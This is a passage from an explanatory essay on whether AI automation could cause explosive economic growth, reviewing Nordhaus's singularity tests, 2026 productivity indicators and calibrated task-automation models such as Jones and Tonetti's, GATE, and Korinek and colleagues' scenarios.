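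Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output may be ambiguous, because the ratio could rise or fall as explosive growth approaches. It might rise at first if machines accumulate before they raise output much, but in an economy that grows by accumulating capital, each unit of capital would eventually produce more and the ratio would fall. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that extends Nordhaus's work, leaves the test out for this reason.

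The evidence also predates the AI systems of the 2020s. In the data and code for the 2021 article, the capital stock file dates from June 2014 and a productivity file from September 2019.

### The same indicators in 2026

Recent productivity figures show no clear acceleration. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates that American productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, just under its long-run average of 2%. A blog post, *Economic Growth and the AI Revolution*, puts growth in total factor productivity at 0.8% for that year, down from 1.5% in 2024.

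Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% over the year to the first quarter of 2026. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes this to factors such as firms running their existing equipment harder, rather than to new technology. Adjusted for how hard they ran it, total factor productivity grew by 0.07%.

The Stanford lab updated its 12 indicators on July 1, 2026, and found "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated six neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. Real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of information capital provided mild evidence, while the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets provided strong evidence.

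The lab compares each indicator with its trend level in 2010, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as "strong" evidence. The lab says only that both shares continue their historical upward trends. The 2026 results therefore resemble Nordhaus's, with the capital and software shares rising slowly and growth not accelerating. One change is that information equipment's share of all equipment, which had been declining, has recovered to its level of the early 2000s.

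### How much warning the tests would give

Nordhaus wrote in 2021 that his tests "can give early warning signs" of a singularity. They can if growth accelerates in the way his model describes. In a blog post titled *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that the data contradicted most of the model's predictions, but called the model "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity". He still thought it set a good standard, and challenged others to find a simple model that fitted the data better.

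Nordhaus's model has no tasks, so computers can escape the limits of labor only if they are good substitutes for it from the beginning. In a model where machines gradually take over tasks, capital and labor can be complements for a century and growth can still explode once machines do everything. The model in *Data-Driven Automation* produces a singularity like Nordhaus's without assuming that computers improve at a fixed rate. In that model, data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but together they reinforce each other and growth becomes unlimited.

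Task models also change what the indicators mean. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the productivity of American capital, measured as in a two-input model, fell by 1.0% a year between 1950 and 2023. They explain that automation spreads the same capital over more tasks, which looks like a loss of productivity. This apparent decline can therefore be a sign that machines are taking over more work. The capital share can also be misleading, since in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues it stays near a third while machines take over almost every task.

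Even in Nordhaus's own model, the capital share would rise slowly at first on the way to a singularity. With his elasticity of 1.25 and computers improving by 10% a year, a capital share of 35% would initially rise by only about 0.7 percentage points a year if capital grew as fast as output. The actual share has risen about two thirds as fast since 2000, so its slow rise is weak evidence that a singularity is a century away.

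Productivity growth would give more warning of an explosion if machines took over the last tasks slowly. If they took over 1% of the original tasks each year, as in the earlier example, governments would have more than 20 years between 5% and 30% annual growth. If AI took over the same tasks within two or three years, the warning would come almost at the same time as the explosion. Nordhaus's negative results are good evidence that no acceleration was under way when he collected his data, but they can't show that the remaining bottlenecks are permanent.

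The Stanford lab has added an indicator that might show a change sooner. It measures the share of spending on a product that ultimately pays for capital rather than labor, counting the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines could reproduce themselves without human work. The share could rise in a single industry, such as electronics, long before it affected national growth, but in electronics it is flat or falling slightly.

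## Calibrated models: how fast growth rises as tasks are automated

Historical data can't show how growth would respond if machines took over tasks much faster than before, so several economists have simulated it. They calibrate their models by choosing numbers such as σ and the investment rate to fit past data or an explicit assumption about AI. The main models all treat tasks as complements, but their results range from 2.5% growth in 2075 to infinite income before 2060.

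### When automation pays for more research

Jones and Tonetti extend the task model behind their 19% estimate and keep σ at 0.3. They add a stock of ideas, Q, which grows through research spending, R:

growth of ideas = constant × R / Q³

Ideas get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research spending. But ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. As machines improve, firms use them for more tasks and output rises. Research spending, a fixed share of output, rises too and produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

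They run the model at two speeds. The first matches American private business since 1950, where machines' productivity at a given task grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The second applies the computer industry's gap of 9.5 points to the whole economy. For each speed, they consider three outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or (the baseline) people's share shrinks toward zero without reaching it.

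At the private-business speed, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. The three endings look the same for the next 75 years, so in this simulation it makes no difference this century whether machines can ever do the last 3% of tasks.

At the computer speed, simulated growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Simulated income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures come from the March 2026 draft and may change. In July, Bayesian Investor quoted 13% for 2040 but expected at least 30%. Simulated growth is already well above recent American productivity growth.

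Whether growth explodes in the baseline depends on the strength of the flywheel, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. Suppose output rises by 1%, and research and investment rise with it. Once the economy has fully adjusted, the extra ideas and machines raise output by a further Φ%. If Φ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and growth settles down. If it is above 1, each round is larger and growth explodes. The formula is

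Φ = ⅓ × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s))

Here θ_K is the percentage by which 1% more ideas raises the productivity of machines, and θ_L is the same percentage for people. The capital share, s, settles at 36%, and the factor of one third reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. With θ_L at 0.5, Φ is 0.95 using the private-business value of θ_K (4.13) and about 2 using the computer value (9.96).

A Φ of 0.95 is very close to the dividing line. With the population growing 1% a year, it implies that income per person eventually grows 19% a year, although the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. A Φ of 0.90 would imply 9%, and 0.97 would imply 32%. No one can measure Φ this precisely, so the private-business simulation is better evidence about this century than about the long run. In Jones and Tonetti's approximation linking Φ to σ, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 with all else equal increases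 Φ from about 1 to 1.3, which is enough for an eventual explosion.

If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes at either speed, even when σ is 0.3. Output depends only on machines, which the economy can buy with its output and which improve every year. Suppose the economy invests 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and the stock of machines is worth 2.5 years of output, as at the start of the simulations. The stock then grows by 3% a year. If each machine also becomes 4% more productive every year, output grows by about 7%. After 18 years each machine produces twice as much, so the same investment rate expands the stock much faster, and output grows by about 15% a year, rising to about 31% after 35 years.

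### Fast growth before most tasks are automated

Jones and Tonetti's economy invests a fixed fifth of its output in capital of all kinds. It has no separate stock of AI workers that could grow faster, an omission that Coey criticized. *GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a model built around such a stock. In this model, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. Together these increase "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for software efficiency. More effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of labor tasks and firms to run more AI workers on each one. Part of the extra output is then reinvested in AI.

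The default ρ of −0.65 corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do roughly 50% to 70% of them.

The reallocation formula reconciles this with the earlier finding that bottlenecks delay fast growth until nearly the end. At σ = 0.61, machines that did 30% of labor tasks in unlimited amounts would make the economy's total labor input about 2.5 times as effective. This is a one-time gain, but it is enough for five years of 20% growth, and during those years AI learns to do more tasks. Growth comes early in GATE because AI workers multiply within a few years, while past automation took generations.

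Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions to the model to slow growth. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. Displaced workers never move to other tasks, which by the formulas above lowers the maximum gain at 40% automation from about 3.7-fold to 2.2-fold. With all three frictions, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia's boom years, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

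Investment is the least believable part of the model. GATE follows the path that an all-seeing planner would choose to maximize the value of present and future consumption. This planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, whereas OpenAI's Stargate project was a $500 billion commitment. The first two frictions reduce the planner's initial spending only to about 15% of world output. As a result, the default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider "extremely unlikely". They can't identify the main reason for the gap between simulated and actual investment. GATE is therefore more useful for showing how growth depends on automation than for predicting dates.

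GATE also does not explicitly model the robots needed for manual work or the time firms take to adopt new technology, and including either would slow growth. It leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI as well, and including that would speed growth up.

Another objection is that GATE has only one consumption good. Its bottlenecks are between the tasks that produce this good, and households always want more of it. Real households buy many goods, so the Baumol effect can also slow growth as spending shifts from some goods to others. *GATE* lists its simple treatment of demand as a limitation. A lower σ between tasks would reproduce some of this slowdown, and Potlogea and Ho find that even much stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration. But a lower σ would not capture a shift in spending toward services provided by people as incomes rise.

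*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) avoids the investment problem by specifying AI's progress directly. It sets σ at 0.5 and calculates what three scenarios would mean for the American economy by January 2030. In these scenarios, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers, and robotics does not advance rapidly.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
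|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labor's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Growth of 15% is only half the explosive threshold, but it is a surprising result from a paper co-written by Jones, who argues elsewhere that faster growth requires eliminating the vast majority of weak links. The difference again comes from how fast AI is adopted. The share of tasks done with AI rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% three and a half years later, so the economy gets a large level effect in a short time.

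Without robots, that growth would eventually end. Suppose AI did all cognitive work for free, and investors supplied as much capital as firms wanted at an unchanged return. People would still do the other 38% of labor's tasks. With σ at 0.5, output per worker could rise about sevenfold, enough for roughly seven years of 30% annual growth.

The extreme scenario also depends on how fast the economy can add capital, such as data centers. By 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI, and this adds more to output than the rise in productivity does. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds fairly strongly to higher returns. The gain in output is 32% under this assumption, 21% if capital responds much more weakly, and 43% if unlimited capital is available at an unchanged return.

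Displaced workers also take time to find other work, and 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed in January 2030. If displaced workers could change occupations immediately, the paper's equations would give an output gain of roughly 43% instead of 32%. Slow reallocation reduces the gain by about a quarter but doesn't prevent the acceleration.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, and ran the answers of those who completed every question through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

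### When automated research is enough

AI adds very little to growth through research in these scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. The research budget is a share of output, so AI increases research only by making the economy bigger. A budget about a third larger raises the growth of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year. Even if the budget stayed that much larger forever, the stock of ideas would end up only about 10% larger, because new ideas get harder to find.

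The model also leaves out a feedback loop, since new ideas make workers more productive but don't improve AI or help it take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues instead include any gains from AI improving itself in the productivity gains they assume. They acknowledge that their model can't produce an explosion driven by research and describe its effects on innovation as a likely lower bound.

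*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek also co-wrote, puts this loop at the center of its model. In the model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

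A simplified example with one sector shows how the condition works. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates even without new chips. If r is below 1, the loop dies out. Korinek and colleagues use a value of about 0.35 for the American economy as a whole, so the software loop would die out if software ideas were as hard to find as ideas in general. Explosive growth would then also require other loops, for example if better software sped up chip design and the extra output paid for more chips.

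In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research leads to a singularity within six years if AI also automates 5% of the other sectors. This seriously challenges the weak-link objection, because people would still do most of the work outside software research at the start. But the simulation assumes that no human bottleneck remains in software research. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough, but the objection still applies where automation is slow.

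### Why the results differ

| Model | σ | What AI or machines take over | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 0.3 | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year at first | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 0.3 | 4% of remaining tasks a year at first | Nearly 10% by 2040, usually infinite before 2060 |
| Potlogea and Ho, default | 0.61 | 30% of labor tasks | Above 20% |
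| Potlogea and Ho, three frictions | 0.61 | 40% of labor tasks | 12% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.5 | 30% of labor tasks by 2030 | 15% in 2030 |
| Davidson and colleagues | – | All software research, 5% of other sectors | Singularity within six years |

The pace of automation explains the largest differences in projected growth. Jones and Tonetti use the same σ in both simulations, so the gap between 2.5% growth in 2075 and infinite income before 2060 comes entirely from how fast machines improve and take over tasks. Korinek and colleagues also keep σ fixed, and their projected growth in 2030 still ranges from 2.4% to 15.4%.

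A rule that follows from Jones and Tonetti's model makes it possible to compare pace with σ. While the capital share is steady,

growth per person ≈ rate at which people improve + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If people improve by 0.5% a year and the population grows by 1%, total growth of 30% requires x to be about 20% when σ is 0.3, 14% when it is 0.5, and 11% when it is 0.61. The choice of σ therefore changes the required pace by less than a factor of two. The pace itself varies much more, from 1.7% a year in American history to an average of about 9% in the extreme scenario. σ matters more for the total gain from near-complete automation and for whether the private-business flywheel eventually explodes.

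The supply of AI labor explains why GATE produces such fast growth so soon. Its planner spends about a quarter of world output on AI at the start, which quickly creates a huge AI workforce and expands the range of tasks it can do. In Davidson and colleagues' model, better software can achieve part of this without new chips. In Korinek and colleagues' results, extra output ranges from 21% to 43% depending on how readily investors supply capital. Many disagreements over σ produce a range about as wide.
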